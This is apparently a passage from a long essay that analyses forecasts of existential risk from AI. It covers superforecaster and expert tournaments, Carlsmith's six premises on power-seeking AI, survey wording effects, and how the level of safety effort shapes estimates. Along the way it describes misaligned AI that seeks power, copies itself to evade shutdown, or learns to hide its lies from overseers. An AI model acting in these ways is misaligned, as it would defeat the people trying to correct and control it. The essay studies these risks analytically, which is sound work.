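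The worst case matters more for AI than for most engineering because a misaligned superintelligence might search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, whereas wind doesn't seek out the weakest point of a bridge. It is also harder to choose a design that people can check when, as MIRI emphasises, training produces internal workings that nobody designed.

Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate at large scale. If AI systems take a trillion actions a year and one in a billion goes badly wrong, there will be a thousand failures a year. Research that made them a thousand times rarer would still leave about one a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether people can recover from each failure, and none of the theorems cover recovery.

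## The superforecasters' view that catastrophe is unlikely even if alignment is hard

Superforecasters generally expect people to contain AI failures before the damage becomes irreversible, so they can think alignment is hard and still put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 1 percent. Their forecasts come mainly from two exercises that began in 2022, a tournament on many kinds of existential risk and a review of one long argument for worrying about AI.

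### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These totals may be swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

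Over four stages, participants revised their own forecasts and wrote out their reasons in teams. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast.

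In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These are the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
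| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the experts saw about a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI caused a catastrophe, and the superforecasters about 18 percent. They disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

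Neither outcome is equivalent to a failure of alignment. Some forecasters were thinking of militaries that rely on AI and accidentally start a nuclear war, which could happen even if the AI did what its users intended. Conversely, if AI systems permanently took control but left most people alive, that would not count as either outcome.

Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the experts as a whole were an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. Experts who volunteer for months of debate about existential risk and stay to the end may be more worried than others in their fields.

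The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, below the superforecasters' median. But that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

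Small differences between such low numbers probably mean little. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. Superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities, but nobody has measured how much the wording affects their forecasts.

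After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can replace human labour completely, arrives by 2070. In the tournament, the superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. With AGI assumed, their median rose to 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' in the original forecast, but only a little over twice as high for 2200 once both groups assumed AGI. Much of the original difference was therefore about when dangerous AI would arrive rather than what would follow.

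### The reasons the forecasters wrote down

Hadshar lists two core arguments in the teams' written summaries, one about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter and the other about whether it would have any practical way to kill so many people. The teams also disagreed about whether people would respond to the danger in time, which is more useful for judging what effort can achieve.

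One team said its optimists expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk, while its pessimists didn't seem to think regulation was possible. Forecasters with low estimates expected people to stay in the loop and keep AI away from nuclear weapons. One of them could imagine the countries where most AI researchers want to live passing laws to push them towards safer work. Others pointed out that AI safety was already popular and would keep growing, and that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no past cases to draw on. Another argument was that AI systems might keep one another in check.

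Forecasters with high estimates of the risk thought that companies and armies would hand control to AI because it was faster and more efficient. They expected people to discount a threat that sounded strange, or to be too busy with ordinary dangers such as cancer and car accidents. They also thought developers might get only a few attempts at aligning a very capable system. One team cited a forecasting contest in which people underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team acknowledged that a single benchmark isn't much evidence.

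The optimists' case resembles Rohin Shah's. They expected safety work to increase as the danger became clearer, and their low estimates of the risk assume this increase. That is reasonable for forecasters, who have to predict what people will do, but it makes the estimates a poor guide to what would happen if people did nothing.

The practical argument against extinction was that killing everyone is very hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. One team argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate these groups than people have to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters also expected the armed forces of several countries to attack an AI that was trying to take over mines and chip factories. Others replied that an AI might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen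 from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

This argument gives fairly strong reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but only weak reason to doubt that humans would lose control. Humans could survive as raccoons do, with no say over what happens to the world. If AI systems left a few million people alive in deserts and jungles, the tournament would not have counted that as extinction, though most people who worry about existential catastrophe would say one had occurred.

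Participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from general beliefs about how well societies cope with danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a later debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, lists the adequacy of society's response among the main sources of disagreement.

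Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several teams had recorded the argument that deep learning would need a fundamental breakthrough to produce AGI, and that argument looks much weaker now. The arguments about regulation and human resistance don't depend on slow AI progress in the same way, although people would have less time to respond if progress were fast.

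### Carlsmith's six premises

A tournament forecast combines all of these judgments into one number. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated them into six premises about what will happen by 2070. His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what would follow from gaining power over people.

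Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy, which then employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom had AI expertise, answered independently in September 2022. They and others then discussed the questions on a shared platform and could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023. The superforecasters' figures below are the medians from that round.

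| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems. | 65% | 80% |
| **2. Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 90% |
| **3. Alignment difficulty.** Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet, are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
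| **4. High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do, say, over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 25% |
| **5. Disempowerment.** This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% | 5% |
| **6. Catastrophe.** That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% |
| **Stated total** | **5%** | **1%** |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. For example, the superforecasters' 5 percent is their chance that AI disempowers humanity, given that misaligned AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the premises without these conditions. That version may be easier to debate, but multiplying its probabilities would not generally give the chance that all the premises are true.

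The superforecasters gave the third premise a higher probability than Carlsmith did, so in this sense they thought alignment was harder. But the premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that are attractive to deploy. Their 58 percent is not a probability that alignment will fail, because developers might build safe systems despite the difficulty, or notice that an attractive system was unsafe and not deploy it.

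A forecaster can accept the third premise and still doubt the fourth. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the leading arguments for both rest on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Someone who accepts that idea can still expect people to catch most attempts to gain power while they are small. The fourth premise also sets a threshold of about a trillion dollars, and a system that stole a few million would fall far short of it.

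### Where the disagreement lies

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives about 0.21 for Carlsmith (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40) and about 0.42 for the superforecasters (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58). The superforecasters therefore thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people will be able to build dangerous systems, will want to build them, and will find safe ones much harder to build.

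Carlsmith's probabilities for the last three premises multiply to about 0.25 (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95), and the superforecasters' multiply to 0.005 (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40). Carlsmith's figure is about 50 times as high. Their disagreement is almost entirely about what happens once people have found alignment hard.

Multiplying one premise at a time shows where the answers separate:

| All premises true up to and including | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
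|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage. A 10 percent chance of that happening by 2070 would be a serious problem even if nothing worse followed. They disagree most about whether power-seeking on that scale would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith put the chance at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5 percent.

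If the superforecasters adopted Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment and kept their other answers, the product of their estimates would rise from 0.2 to 1.7 percent. If they instead adopted his view of alignment's difficulty, it would fall only to 0.14 percent. Faster AI progress would matter even less, since raising their first premise from 80 to 100 percent would increase the product to just 0.26 percent. Someone could therefore accept that dangerous systems are certain to arrive and still hold most of this view.

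The gap on the last premise is partly about values. When the 21 superforecasters answered separately, nine put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 95 percent or more, and eight put it at 20 percent or less, so few were near the median of 40 percent. Carlsmith mentions that it might not be a catastrophe if AI systems came to share good values, or if they were conscious and happy. He is more interested in whether people chose to share power than in whether they kept all of it.

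### Why the total is 1 percent and the product is 0.2

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their stated total was 1 percent. Group medians can't be multiplied because each one can come from a different person, so the difference doesn't mean the superforecasters made an arithmetical mistake. The medians in Bensinger's survey couldn't be subtracted for the same reason.

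Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises:

| Person | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Chloe | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Median** | **20%** | **20%** | **20%** |

The two medians for the premises multiply to 4 percent, but the median total is 20 percent, even though everyone's arithmetic is right. With other answers, the product could be higher than the median total. This happened in September 2022, when the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9 percent while the median of their totals was 0.3 percent.

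Some people's stated totals also didn't match the product of their six probabilities. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent, but the stated total was 15 percent. Another's multiply to less than 0.01 percent, but the stated total was 5 percent. They may have been including catastrophes that don't require all six premises to be true, or trusting a direct judgment of the total more than the product. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the risk may push estimates down.

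The 1 percent figure is therefore the better summary of the group's view of the overall risk, while the six medians are more useful for finding the source of the disagreement. By either measure, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is well below Carlsmith's.

The superforecasters also gave a 6 percent chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control of it will drive humanity extinct or drastically limit its future by 2200. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40 percent chance, so together these answers imply about a 2.4 percent chance of AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200. That is more than twice their 1 percent total for 2070, and it excludes catastrophes from AGI that arrives later. The question covers 130 more years and doesn't split the estimate into six steps. Quoting only the 1 percent makes superforecasters sound less concerned about AI than they are.

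### Whether people would correct a failure

The estimates differ most on the step Carlsmith calls "correction," in which people notice that a system is gaining power it shouldn't have and stop it. There are good arguments on both sides. Correction could be as simple as a lab seeing its AI try to open a Bitcoin wallet and switching it off, but it would be much harder if the AI had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

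An AI that wanted power might not be able to get it. It would need money, computing power and perhaps factories, and it would have to hide its activities from governments, banks and data centres. Hacking skills that are brilliant by today's standards might still fail against the defences of 2050, some of which other AI systems would run. A frightening incident could also lead to product recalls, new laws or even an international ban. Accidents at nuclear plants contributed to countries such as the US using less nuclear power, and people have largely avoided cloning humans. These precedents support the superforecasters' low estimate, since a trillion dollars of damage would be hard to ignore.

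But Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings would be overoptimistic. Like Shah's colleague, he worries that people would wrongly believe they had fixed a deceptive system, for example because punishing it for lying had taught it to tell only the lies they wouldn't detect. Some companies or governments would continue even with clear evidence of danger, because they saw the risk as small or the rewards as large. Climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith was writing, though scientists had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus in the 1980s.

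If the trillion-dollar failure is a series of thefts and accidents over several years, people have time to learn from it, and the superforecasters' 5 percent may be about right. But if it is the first day of a successful takeover, the warning comes too late. Carlsmith doesn't think disaster requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but he expects failures to be harder to correct when capabilities rise quickly. People who expect AI to automate its own development therefore have a reason to estimate more than 5 percent.

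Society's response to a danger can also be strong but harmful. Carlsmith suspects that the reduction in nuclear power did more harm than good. A government that reacted to an AI disaster by banning the most visible products might leave the most dangerous research alone.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith raised his total from 5 percent to above 10 percent in May 2022, four months before the first superforecasters answered. The 5 percent figure is useful for comparing the premises because it corresponds to the numbers in the table, but it understates how far apart he and the superforecasters were by the end.

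When the results came out in 2023, Carlsmith said they had not changed his view much. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and without persuasive ones he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on a question so many years away. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last premise, because whether disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

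He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate. Superforecasters had now studied the arguments in two separate projects and given lower estimates than his both times. Economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth from AI, and financial markets didn't seem to be pricing it in. He also recognised that good forecasters might be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it. If so, finding nothing new in their reasons wouldn't be enough to dismiss their estimates.

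A small change seems right. The superforecasters' record is on short-range questions, and even there it doesn't clearly set them apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side moved the other much in the tournament's discussions.

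### What the low estimates imply about effort

Forecasters were not asked in either exercise for the odds at several levels of effort. The questions about AGI varied only whether and when it arrives, and Carlsmith's premises don't specify how much safety research is done. Forecasters who gave the same overall estimate could therefore disagree about what effort achieves, like Ruth and Omar in the earlier example.

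One forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent because they think taking over the world is too difficult even for very capable AI, whatever people do. Another might give the same estimate because they think governments and companies will almost certainly respond well, and would put the risk much higher if they didn't. Only the second forecaster would see much point in preparing a response.

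Some of the reasons forecasters gave in the tournament hold whatever people do about AI risk, while others depend on people acting. Remote tribes would be hard to kill whether or not anyone funds safety research, but regulation helps only if someone writes and enforces it. Nobody knows how much each kind of argument contributed to the median forecasts. If a government took 0.38 percent or 1 percent as a reason to do nothing, it could remove some of the effort the forecasters were counting on.

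If every trillion-dollar failure led to disempowerment, and the superforecasters' other probabilities for Carlsmith's premises stayed the same, multiplying them would give about 4.2 percent instead of 0.2 percent. By this rough estimate, the obstacles they expect a power-seeking AI to meet remove about 4 percentage points of risk. Some of those obstacles are physical, and others require people to act.

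Alignment research would mostly affect an earlier step in the chain. If it halved the chance that aligned AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that is still attractive to deploy, and changed nothing else, both total risk estimates would halve. Carlsmith's would fall by about 2.6 percentage points and the superforecasters' by about 0.1, or by half a point using their stated 1 percent. The superforecasters might still think the research worth funding, because half a percentage point of existential risk is a lot.

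Their answers about money suggest that they did. When both groups in the tournament divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, they gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only once, at the end of the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks. They may have thought AI was getting too little attention compared with nuclear weapons, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one by 2100. None of these questions separated alignment research from regulation or other ways of reducing AI risk.

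## How the wording of the condition changes the probability

Some of the difference between these estimates comes from how the questions are worded rather than from beliefs about AI. People give different numbers when a question names a particular cause, asks for odds instead of a percentage, or divides one judgment into several. Stating how much effort goes into alignment removes some of the ambiguity but creates another problem, since people may spend heavily on alignment because it is hard.

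### Three versions of one question

Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question is the cleanest way to measure the effect of wording, since the groups should then hold much the same beliefs. AI Impacts does this in its surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people took. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

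| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a virus, for example. The narrower question should therefore get the lower answer, but it got the higher one. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The medians were also 5 percent for the broader question and 10 percent for the narrower one in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version.

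Naming a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. Or some respondents may have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated how likely extinction would be after it, a conditional probability that should be higher. The results don't show which explanation is right.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. Across the three versions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent ranged only from 41 to 51 percent. Grace (2025) reasonably argues in *FAQ* that the similar answers make the main finding robust: the median researcher sees at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction. But a difference of 3 points matters more to someone estimating the value of research, because it is a third of the reduction that respondents to the 2020 survey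 expected, on average, from the future work of three whole movements.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the broadest question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Comparing that median with the 2023 figure for "inability to control" would wrongly suggest that opinion hadn't changed.

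Every respondent in 2023 was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9 percent, well below all three means in the table. It should be at least as high as those means, because respondents had to assume that the dangerous technology exists, and the category includes terrible outcomes other than extinction. Having to leave room for the good outcomes probably lowered their answers, so people may give more pessimistic answers when asked only about failure than when asked about success and failure together.

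Wording also affects how much research time people have in mind. Respondents who gave the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for particular years implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. So a question about whether researchers will solve alignment "before AI outperforms people" leaves the amount of research very unclear, even if everyone agrees on how many people will be doing it.

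### Asking about alignment's difficulty and priority

AI Impacts has asked about alignment more directly, but didn't ask for a probability of success. It summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

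Yet 70 percent said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does, and this rose to 72 percent in 2024. These answers are compatible because respondents were making different comparisons. In the priority question, they compared safety research, defined broadly enough to include policy work, with its present level. In the question about Russell's problem, they compared that problem with the rest of AI research. Quoting only one answer could make researchers seem either to want much more safety work or to see nothing special about alignment.

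Some changes of wording have no detectable effect on the answers. AI Impacts found none when it added work on biased models to the examples of safety research in one version of the priority question. This makes it hard to guess in advance which words will matter.

A later survey did add a condition related to effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard event. The poll reused AI Impacts' broadest question but added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The added word can't explain the whole difference, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after a lot of AI progress. No second group saw the original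 wording, so the size of the word's effect is unknown.

People also drop conditions and definitions when they repeat a result, as they did with Rohin Shah's 90 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the headlines about the 2023 survey were variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

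### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording comes from the answer format. In surveys of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked college graduates for the risk of extinction as a percentage, and the median was 5 percent. It then had people answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, and the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a gap of nearly the same size for existential risk from AI.

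A plausible explanation is that people treat 1 percent as about the smallest answer a percentage question allows. Somebody who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1 or 2 percent because it wouldn't occur to them to write 0.00001. But the odds format isn't necessarily more accurate. Examples of very rare events could pull people's answers too low, and whole percentages could keep them too high. We can't tell from the experiment which had more influence, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time.

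Graduates without much knowledge of the subject should be easier to sway than specialists. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, in a forum discussion of the institute's tournament, expected a weaker effect on superforecasters and on the experts, who mostly had settled views already. A reader agreed, but pointed out that the effect could be hundreds of times weaker and still change the estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which is some indirect evidence that further examples wouldn't make their estimates fall sharply.

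The format matters most for small probabilities. Someone who thinks alignment has an even chance of success will give about the same answer whether they write it as "50 percent" or "1 in 2." But the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI is low enough that a different format might have changed it a lot.

Suppose Priya says that a research programme would cut the risk of extinction from 4 percent to 2 percent. If the question had asked for odds, she might have said from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20 million. The programme halves the risk in both answers, but the absolute reduction is 400,000 times larger in the first. Asking by what factor research would change the risk may therefore give more stable answers than asking for two probabilities. That factor alone wouldn't tell a government how much to spend, because spending also depends on the size of the initial risk.

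An open-ended question can make the risk seem even less prominent. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Some people probably assign a probability that high and still worry more about things they expect to happen sooner.

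### Splitting the question into steps

Questioners can also divide an outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the results, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. Critics object that people rarely keep to that assumption when estimating the later steps, and call the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. Enough uncertain steps make almost any outcome look unlikely. Six steps at 70 percent each multiply to 12 percent, and six at 50 percent to less than 2 percent.

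People who use the method may hesitate to give any step a probability of 95 percent or more, even when that is warranted. They may judge a later step by today's conditions instead of assuming that all the earlier steps have come true. They may also omit other routes to the same outcome.

The reply is that people can look for these mistakes in the inputs and correct them. They can also estimate the total directly and ask why it differs from the product. A single overall estimate can't be checked this way, and it doesn't show where two people disagree. This seems right, but it means the product is only one estimate to weigh against others.

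*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reverses the method by listing four ways in which humanity could survive. Science might never produce AI powerful enough to be a threat. Humanity might ban such AI. Powerful AI systems might have goals that stop them from destroying humanity, which the paper calls alignment. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems, which it calls oversight. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their probabilities of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. "Destroyed" covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy over a few thousand years.

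If each way of surviving has a 50 percent chance of working, the risk is 6.25 percent. At 90 percent each it is 1 in 10,000, and at 10 percent each it is 66 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reject the most optimistic estimate and think the risk is probably at least 5 percent. They point out that even if someone is 80 percent sure that scientific barriers or a ban will keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough, a risk of 5 percent still requires a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work.

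Multiplying the probabilities that each way to survive fails tends to give a higher estimate of the risk, because people are sceptical of specific stories about the distant future, and here the stories are about survival. Suppose someone gives 30 percent to each of four steps towards catastrophe. The product is 0.8 percent. If the same person gives 30 percent to each of four ways to survive, each fails with a probability of 70 percent, and the product is 24 percent, about 30 times higher. Multiplying failures doesn't automatically raise the estimate, though. Adding a fifth way to survive would lower it, and the paper acknowledges that its list may be incomplete.

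Splitting can also change how valuable alignment research appears. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters is hopeful about alignment and puts the total risk at 21.6 percent. Another puts more hope in a ban and arrives at 47.9 percent. If research raised the chance of alignment by 10 percentage points and changed nothing else, the risk would fall by 4.3 points for the first forecaster and by 6 for the second. The drop is larger for the second forecaster, who trusts alignment less, because that forecaster thinks the other safeguards are more likely to fail.

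But research may also change the other factors. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans the development of stronger systems, and in 2040 one of them bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing an accident can make a ban less likely, not that people should let accidents happen. Respondents who were told to assume better alignment research, with everything else the same, would have to ignore this effect.

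### Learning about effort and causing it

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people choosing a safety strategy may need the probability of doom given that strategy rather than the overall probability. "Given" can mean either learning that the world has adopted the strategy or making the world adopt it. The calculations for Ruth and Omar at the start assumed that the probability is the same in both cases, but it often differs.

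Suppose alignment has a 60 percent chance of being easy and a 40 percent chance of being hard, with the following odds.

| If alignment is | Success at low effort | Success at high effort | Chance that the world makes a high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 20% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 80% |

High effort helps in both cases, especially when alignment is hard. It is also more common when alignment is hard, perhaps because alarming failures persuade governments to pay for research. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, these numbers would occur on average:

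| | Low-effort worlds | Successes among them | High-effort worlds | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 480 | 432 | 120 | 114 |
| Hard | 80 | 16 | 320 | 160 |
| Total | 560 | 448 (80%) | 440 | 274 (62%) |

A forecaster who learned only that effort had been low should put the chance of success at 80 percent, and one who learned only that it had been high should put it at 62 percent. The second estimate is lower because high effort is a sign of a hard problem, not because research reduces the chance of success. Alignment is easy in 86 percent of the low-effort worlds and in 27 percent of the high-effort ones. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker.

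Now suppose somebody imposes an effort level on all 1,000 worlds, whether alignment is easy or hard. With low effort, 540 of the easy worlds and 80 of the hard ones succeed, or 62 percent in total. With high effort the numbers are 570 and 200, or 77 percent. Imposing high effort therefore raises the chance of success by 15 points. (That 62 percent appears in both comparisons is a coincidence.)

The bias can also go the other way. If competent governments both fund more research and make alignment easier in other ways, high effort might occur in 80 percent of easy worlds and 20 percent of hard ones. Learning that effort was high would raise the chance of success from 39 to 89 percent, but imposing high effort would add only 15 percentage points. Some of the gap between Greenblatt's 7 and 75 percent estimates of takeover risk could come from imagining a world that is more sensible as well as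 better funded.

To get the two answers a funder needs, a question has to say where the extra research effort comes from, and the source must not be evidence of how hard alignment is. For example, the question could use a lottery: "Next month, a lottery will decide whether alignment research gets ten times its present funding for a decade. How likely is alignment to succeed if it wins the money, and if it doesn't?" Respondents should keep their current beliefs about alignment and about governments in both cases, but still count any effects of the money. If the extra researchers persuaded a government to regulate AI, for example, that would be part of the effect of funding them.

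Bensinger's survey came fairly close to this, though some respondents still inferred that people in a world with a huge research effort must be more careful. Respondents would have less reason to infer this if the effort were the result of luck, as in a lottery.

### The same problem in prediction markets

Traders in conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition doesn't occur, face the same difficulty. Robin Hanson, one of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed, has proposed a system of government called futarchy that would use these markets to choose policies. People would bet on how well things would go under each option, and the government would choose the one with the best price.

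The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even a perfect market would give the wrong kind of probability. If the price of an outcome given some policy is 90 cents on the dollar, people who see the policy adopted should expect the outcome with 90 percent probability, but they can't infer from the price what would happen if they adopted the policy themselves. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same argument earlier, using an imaginary US presidential election in which a society that followed the market would make the wrong choice.

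Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* and, as the title suggests, he considers the problem minor. One of his solutions is for a government to promise to make a small share of its decisions at random, with bets counting only in those cases. Since a random choice gives no information about the state of the world, the market price would measure the policy's effect. But traders would have to tie up money in bets that would probably be cancelled.

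Another defence of futarchy, that its prices don't have to be accurate as long as the better option gets the higher one, fails in the alignment example. The market would price success at 80 cents given low effort and 62 cents given high effort, so a government that followed it would choose low effort and lower the probability of success by 15 percentage points.

The problem would also disappear if traders already knew everything that decision-makers would know when they chose, because they would then learn nothing new from the decision. That may be realistic for a decision due next week, but it is much less so for alignment, where governments will probably choose how hard to try after seeing failures that nobody can predict today. Surveys have an advantage here, because researchers can ask survey respondents to imagine a lottery, whereas a market has to hold one for its prices to mean anything.

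### Naming the safeguard

Respondents still need to know what the effort consists of. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a good model because it named particular capabilities and safeguards. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

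In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 percent a year to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI systems had several new capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The institute then asked the experts to assume mitigation measures, including safeguards on AI models and a legal requirement for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Their estimates fell "back close to baseline levels," according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.

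The experts thought AI could make such an epidemic five times as likely, and that governments and companies could prevent most of the increase. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that AI systems had already reached some of the thresholds in the capability condition. If that finding is right, the 0.3 percent baseline was out of date when the study appeared.

The design leaves some ambiguity. A country might pass a screening law because of a frightening near miss, so learning about the law would be bad news as well as good. Respondents also had to judge how well companies would comply. But a phrase such as "enough safety research" is much more ambiguous.

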